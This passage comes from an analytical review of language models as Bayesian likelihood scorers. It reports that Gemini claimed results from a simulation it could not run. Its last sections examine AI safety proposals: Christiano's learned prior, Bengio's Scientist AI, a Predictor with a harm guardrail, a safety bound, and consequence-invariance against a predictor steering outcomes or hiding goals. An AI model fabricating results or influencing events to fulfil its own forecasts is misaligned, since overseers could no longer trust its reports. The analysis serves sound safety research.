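A scorer can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the number game, scoring the numbers in sequence gave a likelihood ratio of 47 to 1 for "powers of two" over "even numbers", about 100 times smaller than the correct 4,800 to 1. If a program then applies Bayes' rule to those scores, it combines them correctly and the true rule still ranks first. A perfect scorer can also rank the wrong rule first. If the true rule is "even numbers", there is a 1 in 4,800 chance that all four draws are powers of two, and exact likelihoods will then favour "powers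 of two". Counting how often the true rule ranks first is therefore a weak test of the likelihood, because it misses every error too small to change the ranking.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

*From Prompts to Posteriors* first tests whether the probabilities that models state follow the rules of probability, by looking for Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that look fair at someone's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. One exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88 per cent chance that it would not. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.23 and get back $1.

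The test used 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions. Ten paired a question with its negation, ten paired two wordings of one question, and ten used a series of six thresholds, where a narrower event should never be more probable than a wider one. For example, Gemini gave Nvidia's stock an 80 per cent chance of closing below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90 per cent chance of closing below $140. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

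These rates count every violation, however small, and the models' answers vary randomly from call to call, so a rate above 50 per cent could come from small inconsistencies. At least one pair of wordings is also questionable. The first is about whether courts will "block" some postal-ballot restrictions, and the second is about whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5 was not necessarily incoherent when it gave the first 70 per cent and the second 60.

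### Animals and invented proteins

The researchers then tested how models update over a series of observations. In 20 Questions, the hidden answer was one of 40 animals, but the model could consider any animal. They got the model's posterior by asking it how probable it was that each candidate fitted all the answers so far, then dividing by the total. They got the reference posterior by asking the same model for the probability of each answer separately and multiplying the results. For example, if a model gives each of three answers a probability of 0.9 for a zebra, the zebra's fit to all three should be 0.73. This checks only whether the model combines its own likelihoods correctly, so a model that wrongly believed that platypuses bear live young could still get a perfect score.

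ProteinWorld compares the model's answers with an external reference. A program generates worlds with invented names for proteins, their attributes and the available experiments, so the model can't rely on what it knows about real proteins. The test used five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and each class was the true answer once per world. The prompt gives the prior and the exact distribution of every attribute, and the model must return the posterior.

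In the simple version, each attribute has a normal distribution and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. One example has four classes with equal priors and a measured value of −1.47. For the class Xylocorein, the attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, which gives the measurement a probability density of 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, which gives a density of 0.012. The likelihood ratio is therefore 29 to 1 in favour of Xylocorein. The other two classes are practically ruled out, so the correct posterior is 96.7 per cent for Xylocorein and 3.3 per cent for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3 and 35.7 per cent. Since the priors were equal, this implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1, an error of 2.8 nats from a single observation. With reasoning, Gemma's answer was exact.

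Without reasoning, all five models did badly in both games. By the end, they gave the true answer an average probability more than 30 percentage points lower than did a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that support it came close to the exact posterior in the simple ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off when the model used up its reasoning budget. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

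In the hard version, attributes depend on each other and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The likelihood is then an average over all possible attributes a:

P(y | h) = ∫ P(y | a) × P(a | h) da

This integral has no exact solution, so the reference comes from 30,000 random samples per class. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors after two experiments in one such world.

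| Class | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that the integral had no exact solution, then reported results from a simulation it could not run. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two classes that together have a 42 per cent chance of being right, an error that no later evidence can correct. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within 1.4 points of the reference for every class.

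The "correct answer" here still depends on how one interprets the prompt. The reference multiplies the likelihoods of the two experiments, which is right if each experiment draws new attributes for the protein. Gemini's program kept the same attributes for both, which seems a better reading of a prompt about a single protein. The same choice arises with "numbers around 30", which could have one width for all the numbers or a new width for each.

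The researchers conclude that reasoning models may no longer need a program to control their updates. They compared a plain prompt with BED-LLM, an earlier system that uses the model only to estimate the probability of an answer given one animal and one question, and calculates the rest itself. With three recent models, the plain prompt identified the animals about as often as BED-LLM did. But the comparison measured only wins in a game about familiar animals, and the researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities between conversations.

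These results are encouraging about models' ability to combine likelihoods, but they don't show that a model can supply one. In ProteinWorld, the prompt gives the likelihood as a mean and a variance, and in 20 Questions nobody checks the model's likelihoods against anything else. A theory in prose would be more like "Xylocorein usually has a low torsion index", and the model would have to estimate how probable a value of −1.47 is if that is true.

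### Finding a hidden rule

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests whether the true hypothesis wins. It uses 22 hidden rules about scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, such as "an odd number of pieces". An agent sees one scene that obeys the rule and one that doesn't, then builds further scenes and predicts whether each obeys it. After a correct prediction, the agent may guess the rule. The game ends after a correct guess or 30 labelled scenes.

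The Bayesian agent uses the Zendo method described earlier, with 25 hypotheses at a time and GPT-5-mini as its language model. A second agent simply prompts GPT-5-mini for a rule. The other two agents search over programs. One builds its vocabulary from the images, and the other has a built-in vocabulary that covers all but one of the rules. The last column of the table comes from a version that uses written descriptions of the scenes instead of images.

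| Agent | Games won, images | Correct label predictions, images | Games won, descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program search, built-in vocabulary | 95.5% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| Prompted model | 44.5% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| Program search, learned vocabulary | 18.2% | 66.6% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian agent | 13.6% | 75.2% | 24.2% |

The Bayesian agent was the best at predicting labels but the worst at finding the rule. Its accuracy may come partly from easy scenes, because each agent predicts labels only for scenes it built itself. A scene is most informative when the remaining hypotheses predict different labels for it, which also makes its label hardest to predict. In the version with descriptions, the Bayesian agent's scenes provided almost no information after about ten examples.

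The likelihood may partly explain the low number of wins. Labels in ZendoWorld are never wrong, so a single mismatch should refute a rule. But the agent uses the fuzzy version of the Zendo likelihood, under which a mismatch can count as little as 3 to 1 against a rule, so refuted rules can keep much of their weight. The agent may also never have thought of the right rule. It won only on the simplest rules, such as "at least 3 blue pieces", and never on rules about odd and even numbers or about how pieces touch. Adding the true rule to the agent's set by hand would help separate these explanations. If the rule then won, the problem was the search, and if it lost, the problem was the scoring or the translation.

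Scoring the games also relies on translation. A language model converts each English guess into a formal language, and a program then compares the result with the true rule. The model is instructed to write something similar if an exact translation is impossible, so some correct guesses may have been counted as wrong.

### Comparing the likelihood itself

Few published studies compare a model's P(D | h) directly with a known generator. The coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues, mentioned earlier, come closest. They used 50 different prompts to state what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads, and measured the probabilities that small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, gave to the tokens "heads" and "tails". Models trained only to predict text generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did slightly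 better, mainly when the coin always or never landed on heads. In the Pythia family, models with 12 billion parameters were not substantially better than much smaller ones.

This is a serious error in a likelihood. If the coin lands on heads 20 per cent of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 70 per cent, the score is on average 0.53 nats per flip lower than with the correct probability. Ten flips of this coin should favour the hypothesis "20 per cent heads" over "80 per cent heads" by 8.3 nats on average, or about 4,100 to 1. A scorer that gives heads 70 per cent under both hypotheses provides no evidence either way.

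Other studies have models draw samples from a distribution described in words and use the sample frequencies to estimate the likelihood. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. They tested 101 probabilities, with 100 samples each and four wordings. Averaged over wordings, the frequency was off by about 0.2 for every model, whereas chance alone would give about 0.03. For Llama 3.1 70B, stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the probability of a 1 reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.12, but the best wording differed between models.

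Llama was much better at judging data than at producing them. Given 100 flips and a stated probability, it nearly always rejected probabilities that were wrong by 0.1 or more. Its few mistakes were mostly rejections of the correct probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it might reject a fair coin after 48 ones in 100 flips, for instance, because 0.48 fits better. The likelihood ratio between the two is only 1.08 to 1, so a model asked for a yes-or-no verdict can reject a correct hypothesis on negligible evidence.

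Newer models still have this problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. When each of 1,000 samples came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed a statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one response, the median model passed 7 per cent of the tests and the best passed 40 per cent. With so many samples, a model can fail because of fairly small deviations, so these pass rates don't measure how many nats a scorer would lose.

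*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a "knowing-doing gap", in which models described the requested distribution correctly in their reasoning and then sampled from a different one. For example, when asked to choose uniformly from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", they seemed to choose "up" more often than the other options. A model could therefore give the right likelihood when asked for it in words and the wrong one through its token probabilities, so testing one method doesn't validate the other.

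A related approach uses a model's probabilities to fill in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that influence it. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) compares networks that use DeepSeek-V3's estimates as priors with networks built from uniform priors or from data alone, across eighty known networks. This tests a model's knowledge of how variables are related, not whether it can give the probabilities that would follow from a theory it rates as false.

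### A direct test

A direct test would start with programs that generate data, since a program gives the exact probability of any result. Someone then describes each program in prose, including how it picks its examples. The scorer sees only the prose and the data. Its error per observation is

error = (1/n) × [ln P̂(D | h) − ln P(D | h)]

where P̂ is the scorer's estimate and n is the number of observations. Such a test can cover only theories that someone is able to write as a program, so it would give indirect evidence at best about a historian's account of a war.

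Each program needs several descriptions, and people should check that they all mean the same thing. The prompts also need controls. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models update on coin flips, uses some prompts that describe the coin as fair, some that say its bias is unknown, and some that don't describe it. It also switches which letter stands for heads, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a belief about the coin.

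Familiar and altered hypotheses should come in matched pairs. "Powers of two" and "one more than a power of two" each cover six numbers from 2 to 100, so each number that fits a rule has a likelihood of 1/6 under that rule. If the scorer does worse on the second rule, the reason can't be how many numbers the rule covers. For theories about the world, one could pair ordinary physics with F = mv and state the probability of each outcome under both.

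The data should come from rival programs as well as from the one described. On data from the described program, the average error can't be above zero, because no distribution predicts data better on average than the one that produced them. Undeserved credit for a false theory therefore appears only on data from other programs. In the earlier mixture with k = 0.5, the error under F = mv is −0.7 nats for a puck that stops and +3.8 nats for a puck that slides on. Also reporting the error in the log-likelihood ratio between rivals would show how much of the error cancels.

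The test must also be large enough to detect small biases, since a bias of 0.1 nats per observation adds up over 50 observations to 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in likelihood. If the error varies between programs with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a test needs about 400 programs to distinguish an average bias of 0.1 nats from zero. Drawing more data from the same few programs would not help, because if the scorer misreads a program's description, the mistake affects every observation from that program.

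## Comparison with human inductive judgments

Most theories written in prose have no generating program to check a scorer against. Cognitive scientists instead compare models with people, which is possible for any theory that people can understand. Agreement with people can support a scorer's interpretation of a sentence, or show that it generalizes from examples the way people usually do, but it can't show that the theory it scores highest is true.

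### What people can settle

People are the authority on what their words mean, so if most English speakers take "numbers around 30" to include 24, a program that rejects 24 implements the phrase incorrectly. One could give people the hypothesis and ask which numbers fit it. The share of people whose answers match each interpretation i would estimate P(i | h), its weight in the average over interpretations.

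In most of the experiments below, people see examples and say what else belongs to the concept. Their answers depend on both the prior and the likelihood, so they don't reveal either one separately. Suppose people who have seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 are considering only "powers of two" and "even numbers", and put the chance that 24 belongs at 2 per cent. Their odds are then 49 to 1 for "powers of two". A scorer with equal priors and a likelihood ratio of 49 matches them exactly, but so does one with the correct ratio of 4,800 and prior odds of 98 to 1 for "even numbers". Varying the number of examples would help to separate the prior from the likelihood, because an error in the likelihood grows with each example while the prior stays the same.

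The number game often has no true answer. As Ellis points out, nothing determines whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60. When there is a true rule, people often miss it. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) reanalyses a large experiment on logical rules in which people classified 78 per cent of objects correctly, compared with the 56 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no".

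### A prior fitted to people's answers

Ellis's method proposes rules in English and runs them as programs. He compared it with the average ratings of eight people in the number game. He tried two priors. One was the log-probability that a small language model assigned to the rule's wording. The other used 384 numerical features of each sentence, with weights fitted to people's ratings.

With 50 to 100 proposals, the first prior matched people's ratings fairly well and the second matched them very closely. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the match significantly worse, even with a fitted prior. DreamCoder, a program-learning system that considered about 10,000 hypotheses, also did worse. GPT-4's own answers differed clearly from people's.

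This close fit is only weak evidence that the likelihood ratios are the right size, because the procedure also fits a temperature T and raises each hypothesis's weight to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a ratio of 4,800 is reduced to 69. If every log-likelihood were twice as large as it should be, doubling the temperature and the log prior would leave the predictions unchanged. The procedure also fits a formula that stretches and shifts the predictions to match the seven-point scale people used for their ratings.

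The experiment on logical rules, a harder test, covered 112 concepts and 1,596 people. Participants saw batches of one to five shapes, picked out those they thought belonged to the concept, and then learned the right answers. With 100 proposals per batch, Ellis's model explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's answers on held-out sequences. GPT-4 alone explained much less. A search over logical formulas fitted somewhat less well than Ellis's model, although it made about a billion proposals and used building blocks chosen for these concepts. Fitting the prior to human judgments was critical because the unfitted prior was highly sensitive to how a rule was phrased.

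The model was also within 3 per cent of human accuracy and made some of the same mistakes as people. One rule accepted an object only if it was the largest in its batch and also blue. Both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue object", which wrongly accepts a blue object when something of another colour is larger. When Ellis fitted the prior to the correct answers rather than to people's answers, the model became slightly more accurate than people but matched their answers less closely.

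The held-out sequences used the same concepts as the sequences used to fit the prior, so a small follow-up study tested two new concepts on 16 new participants. The model correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority color" after two batches. For "shapes with the least common color", it predicted four batches and people needed three. The search over formulas could not express either concept. These results are fairly good evidence that a prior fitted to some concepts carries over to others that people find natural.

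### How language models generalize on their own

Language models used without a Bayesian program tend to generalize differently from people. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* found that a Bayesian model matched people's answers in the number game more closely than language models did. People switched between exact rules and similarity, such as "numbers close to these", and could generalize from a single example. The language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

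An example from *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models across many published experiments, suggests that newer models still do this. After seeing the numbers 15, 39 and 35, two of 11 people said 41 was likely to come next. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, said 41 was likely in all ten of its runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. *CogGym* chose this example from trials with severe disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

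The size principle gives some support to the people who said no. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so the interval, which excludes 41, has a likelihood eight times higher. But a model that gives 41 a 60 per cent chance may say yes every time, so its yes-or-no answers don't show that probability.

The way researchers classify a model's answers can also affect the comparison. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) classified responses by searching for words such as "yes" and "likely". It also measured each model's knowledge of each hypothesis, which is a sensible control because a model that can't reliably recognise multiples of six may fail to use that rule for reasons unrelated to how it weighs evidence.

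### Order effects and limited computation

Piriyakulkij and colleagues model people as keeping a small pool of hypotheses and revising it after each observation. They tested this on 250 list functions, hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. With five proposals, their model predicted which functions people find hard far better than a custom search did with 500,000. On the 100 easier functions, they compared learning curves, which show how accuracy changes from example to example. Their model matched people's curve best for 70 functions. The other 30 were split about equally between the custom search and a version that processed all the examples at once.

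These results are mainly about how people come up with hypotheses, since almost any strict scoring rule would reject a program that gives wrong outputs. The model differs from the custom search because GPT-4 generates plausible programs almost immediately.

People depart more clearly from Bayes' rule in how they respond to the order of examples. Those who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stay with it. If 31 comes sixth instead of second, they tend to settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the exception. This is anchoring, in which an early guess dominates later judgments. Both groups see the same seven numbers, so if the draws are independent, each theory has the same likelihood in both orders. If "around 30" means "within 10", both orders give the earlier ratio of 99 to 1 in favor of "numbers around 30".

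Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduce the anchoring effect without changing the likelihood. Their model keeps a small pool of hypotheses, and new proposals depend on the old ones, so hypotheses favoured early on influence later ones. People anchor more strongly when they have to memorise other numbers at the same time, and cutting the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 has a similar effect.

In Zendo, a game with coloured blocks, people did seven experiments and then classified eight new scenes. Both people and the model were more accurate on scenes that broke the hidden rule than on scenes that obeyed it. The model's pattern may come partly from its likelihood, because the noise settings imply that even someone who knew the rule would say yes to about 70 per cent of the scenes that obey it and no to about 90 per cent of those that don't.

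In Zendo, the model's fit to people first improved with more computation and then worsened. More computation should bring the weighted pool closer to the exact posterior, so past some point a better approximation matches people less well. There is a similar trade-off in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, where fuzzy rules fitted people better than hard rules did but predicted the labels less accurately.

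### What the usual Bayesian model misses

Lake and colleagues measured how much of people's behaviour in the number game the standard Bayesian model leaves unexplained. They first trained a neural network with 30 million parameters on 100,000 artificial games to imitate Tenenbaum's model. On new sets of numbers, the network's outputs had a correlation of 0.997 with the model's. They then trained the network further on people's yes-or-no answers to 178 sets and tested it on 51 others. This second stage lets the network depart from the original prior and likelihood, or from Bayes' rule altogether.

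The table compares this hybrid with models that lack one of its stages and with versions of the Bayesian model fitted directly to people. It gives the log-likelihood of people's answers in nats (higher is better).

| Model | Correlation with people | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | −31,333 |
| Bayesian model, prior fitted to people | 0.67 | −31,419 |
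| Bayesian model, prior and likelihood fitted to people | 0.78 | −28,737 |
| Network trained only on the Bayesian model | 0.65 | −31,436 |
| Network trained only on people | 0.54 | −31,465 |
| Hybrid | 0.81 | −28,158 |

Fitting the prior alone barely helped, while fitting both the prior and the likelihood recovered about 82 per cent of the hybrid's gain. This seems to conflict with Ellis's success in fitting a prior, but the two priors differ. Ellis's prior generalizes through the features of sentences and covers any rule the language model proposes, whereas Lake and colleagues fitted a separate number for each of 5,084 fixed hypotheses. The studies also used different participants and example sets.

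The pair 66 and 78 illustrates how the standard model differs from human judgments. The model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 53 per cent and "even numbers" 5 per cent. Nearly all of that difference comes from the likelihood ratio. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the ratio is (50/16)², or 9.8 to 1, in favour of "multiples of 6". People largely overlooked that rule or found it less compelling, and the hybrid's predictions correspond to a 46 per cent weight on "even numbers". Perhaps few people notice that 78 is divisible by six. If so, the size principle may describe how people weigh the rules they think of, and the standard model's error is that it also includes rules they don't think of.

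Some of the hybrid's predictions for this pair also match the rule "ending in 6", which is inconsistent with 78. After 8, 80 and 48, people and the hybrid both gave some support to "ending in 8", which is inconsistent with 80. People also accepted the other numbers in the 80s, which the hybrid did not predict.

On the logical rules, the hybrid again predicted people's judgments better than the best of 21 earlier Bayesian models. But it was right 69 per cent of the time, the same as the network trained only on a Bayesian model.

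### When a scorer learns from people

A scorer tuned to human judgments will learn people's errors along with their understanding of language. Suppose people who see 31 late in the sequence favour "multiples of three" by 4 to 1, and someone adjusts the likelihood to match them, assuming equal priors. The correct ratio is 99 to 1 against that theory, so the adjustment introduces an error of ln(4 × 99), or about 6 nats. The scorer would also have to give different likelihoods to the same independent draws in a different order.

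Errors learned from short lists can grow on longer ones. A scorer that learned from pairs such as 66 and 78 to treat "multiples of 6" and "even numbers" as equally good would be off by ln(50/16), or 1.14 nats, per example. Over ten examples, the error would compound to a factor of about 89,000. People would presumably notice the pattern long before then, but a likelihood fitted to their answers about pairs might not reflect that.

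When the Bayesian model's likelihood is fitted to people's judgments, each hypothesis can give any probability to any number. "Multiples of 6" could predict 20 if that helps the model match people's answers. The fitted likelihood is still useful for describing behaviour, but it is no longer the probability of the data under the stated rule.

The choice of which people to match also matters. In another experiment that Lake and colleagues modelled, participants aged 18 to 21 classified 78.6 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 65.9 per cent for those aged 60 to 87. The task required participants to remember earlier examples, so a scorer fitted to the older group could reproduce the effects of forgetting as if they reflected how people weigh evidence.

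Someone who wants accurate posteriors could adapt the model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues. Its anchoring comes from the small pool of hypotheses, so they could enlarge the pool beyond the size that best matches people. They would also have to estimate the error rate from data with known labels instead of fitting it to human answers, as the model does for number concepts. They would then use human judgments only to check what each sentence means and to suggest hypotheses worth considering.

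## Which safety claims for a scientist AI survive an imperfect likelihood

A scorer fitted to human judgments copies people's errors, but one early safety proposal, *Learning the Prior* (2020) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, deliberately takes the likelihood from people. Every learning algorithm favours some patterns over others, and the Alignment Newsletter explains that this preference acts as a prior. Christiano worries that a neural network's prior may be worse than a person's, so the network may generalize from its training data in ways that no person would accept.

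Christiano's remedy is to search for a text, z, that makes the training data probable in the eyes of a human reader:

z* = the text z that maximizes ln P_H(z) + Σᵢ ln P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the text z, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that someone who has read z gives to the answer yᵢ to question xᵢ. People can't make millions of such estimates, so a model learns to imitate their judgments. The same model, with z* in its prompt, then answers questions that nobody knows the answer to. Beth Barnes described a simplified version in a 2021 post as "imitative generalization".

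Suppose the training data in the number game cover only the numbers from 1 to 50, and the questions cover 51 to 100. A network trained directly could learn any pattern that fits the training numbers. A person who has read "powers of two" will accept 64 and reject the rest. The objective is the usual sum of log prior and log-likelihood, except that both terms come from imitated people and the search keeps only the best text.

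The best text may mislead its readers. If a false claim raises the log-probability that readers assign to each of 10,000 training answers by 0.01 nats, the total log-likelihood rises by 100 nats, far more than most false claims would lower the log prior. A false claim about something the training data don't test doesn't lower the likelihood at all. Only the prior, P_H(z), can penalize it, and the text can contain arguments that make the claim seem plausible. For a large body of knowledge, z would also be too long for one person to read, so readers would depend on AI assistance. *notes on learning the prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not as a complete plan for alignment.

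### Theories weighted by fit and brevity

The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues (2025) replaces the reader's sense of plausibility with brevity, and it keeps many theories instead of one. If L(h) is the length of a theory in bits, then

P(h | D) ∝ 2^(−L(h)) × P(D | h)

A network called the world model would generate theories with probability proportional to this product. It could be trained as a GFlowNet, for example. A second network, the inference machine, would answer questions by approximating the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

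Large theories and real data each describe only part of the world, so the exact likelihood usually can't be computed. Bengio and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that the inference machine may have to estimate it. They point out that the estimate will underrate theories whose predictions take a lot of computation. For a large molecule, the machine would favour rules from chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, because it can't compute what the equations predict. They consider this useful, since it explains why science needs chemistry and biology as well as physics.

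The same effect could hide a hazard. Suppose a theory implies, after a long calculation, that two drugs interact dangerously. If the machine can't do the calculation and gives each of 20 observations half the probability it should, the theory's likelihood falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, which is the same penalty as making the theory 20 bits longer.

An imperfect likelihood can weaken the claim that a Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. The training objective has a single best solution, and more computation brings the network closer to it. But if the objective contains likelihoods that the network supplies, that solution is the correct posterior only if those likelihoods are correct. The search can also miss a good theory, which then gets no weight however well it predicts the data. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose reducing this risk by giving the system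 every existing scientific theory to evaluate, but that doesn't help with a hazard nobody has thought of.

They also respond to Christiano's 2016 objection that a posterior might favour hypotheses that explain the data but also contain hidden aims. They reply that describing an agent takes extra bits, and ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. Planning would also use computation that the theory needs for prediction, which would lower its likelihood.

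Ten bits equal 6.9 nats, so a scoring error of 0.14 nats per observation in the theory's favour would cancel them after 50 observations. An elaborate agent would take many more bits, and the same error would need more observations to cancel those. The reply also assumes that someone adds the agent to an otherwise complete theory. Christiano had in mind short programs that simulate whole worlds, in which agents arise without a separate description. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that this threat needs more research.

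### A Predictor that separates claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the proposal. Its core is a network called the Predictor, Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability of y given x and a fixed dataset. The paper writes Pₙ for the exact posterior. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and most of his co-authors work, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the Predictor might assign 0.05.

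Before training, a step called contextualization sorts every record into two kinds. It treats measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. It records almost everything else as a claim someone made, with the source and date. If a website says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the dataset records only that the website said so. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't yet have an algorithm for it.

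A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question. The Predictor scores those statements itself, and the system averages over sampled sets of them:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ)

Here zₖ is the k-th set of statements, with truth values drawn from the Predictor's probabilities. If a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor must then account for the claim's truth as a possible cause of someone making it.

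The Predictor in this design still needs likelihoods, because it has to estimate how probable each record is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose the probability that an author writes that a compound is safe is 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One such statement favours safety by 3 to 1, and ten independent statements favour it by about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten authors rely on the same study and repeat its conclusion, their statements together still favour safety by only 3 to 1. A Predictor that misses the common source would greatly underestimate the danger. Contextualization keeps the names and dates, but the Predictor still has to infer who copied whom.

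### The guardrail and the safety bound

The Predictor would also check its own answers. Before releasing one, the surrounding program asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. The program withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no release) ≥ α

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)] and α is a threshold chosen by the designers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working and gives the release of that answer a 30 per cent chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, the difference would be 3.7 nats. An error that raises both log-odds equally cancels, but an error about the effect of releasing the answer does not.

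Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with answering nothing. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof has four steps:

1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from Pₙ.
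2. Let R_shell be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
3. Assume that training raises the dangerous fraction within any band by a factor of at most C_bad.
4. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is then at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands.

To take invented figures, if one untrained Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that fraction a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can directly compute either the initial fraction or the increase from training, so the theorem is only as strong as the arguments that both are small.

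### No incentive to steer outcomes

A predictor that can influence the world could become accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts a loss and then throws the match. Under the proposed safeguard, consequence-invariance, training must never reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The dataset is fixed, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the network based on their errors after deployment. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

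Bengio and colleagues formally define consequence invariance as a symmetry. Swapping future outcomes does not change the Predictor's answers if the swap leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the released predictions affect which way it goes. Left and right are equally probable beforehand, so the Predictor's influence on the marker at position 3 must mirror its influence at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker towards position 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it towards 0, because that pattern is symmetric. The training process must not favour either direction, though the trained Predictor need not be exactly symmetric.

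Likelihood errors barely weaken this claim. If a scorer underrates a theory because it is clumsily worded, training moves the Predictor towards the wrong posterior, but the training signal still doesn't depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. The claim is about what causes the errors and doesn't limit their size.

Consequence-invariance could fail if the likelihoods came from a model with its own preferences. The models that Vitali and Banaji tested condemned a person for a conclusion that followed from the models' own likelihoods. If a model like that scored theories for the Predictor, it could give low scores to unwelcome ones. That would bring preferences about outcomes into training, which consequence-invariance forbids, and those preferences might be hard to detect among ordinary scoring errors.

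The rule also makes some errors harder to fix. If a deployed guardrail underestimates a certain kind of harm, developers can't use that fact to choose a better version from the same training run. They can update the dataset for the next run to include what happened. That helps if the Predictor lacked data, but not if it gives the wrong likelihoods to the data it has.

### Errors that agree without a goal

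The argument that R_shell is small depends on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm follows. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

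If the errors aren't independent, the figure can change completely. If one Predictor in a thousand has a single bias that causes all 10,000 errors, at least one in a thousand is dangerous. Requiring more errors for harm to occur doesn't reduce this fraction if the same bias causes the additional errors too.

An appendix to the paper makes the rarity argument geometrically. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. Suppose m of these dimensions matter for a particular harm. If every direction is equally common, the average share of squared error that falls on those m dimensions is m/d. The probability that the share is at least v, for v above m/d, is at most

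exp[−(d/2) × (v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], with b = m/d

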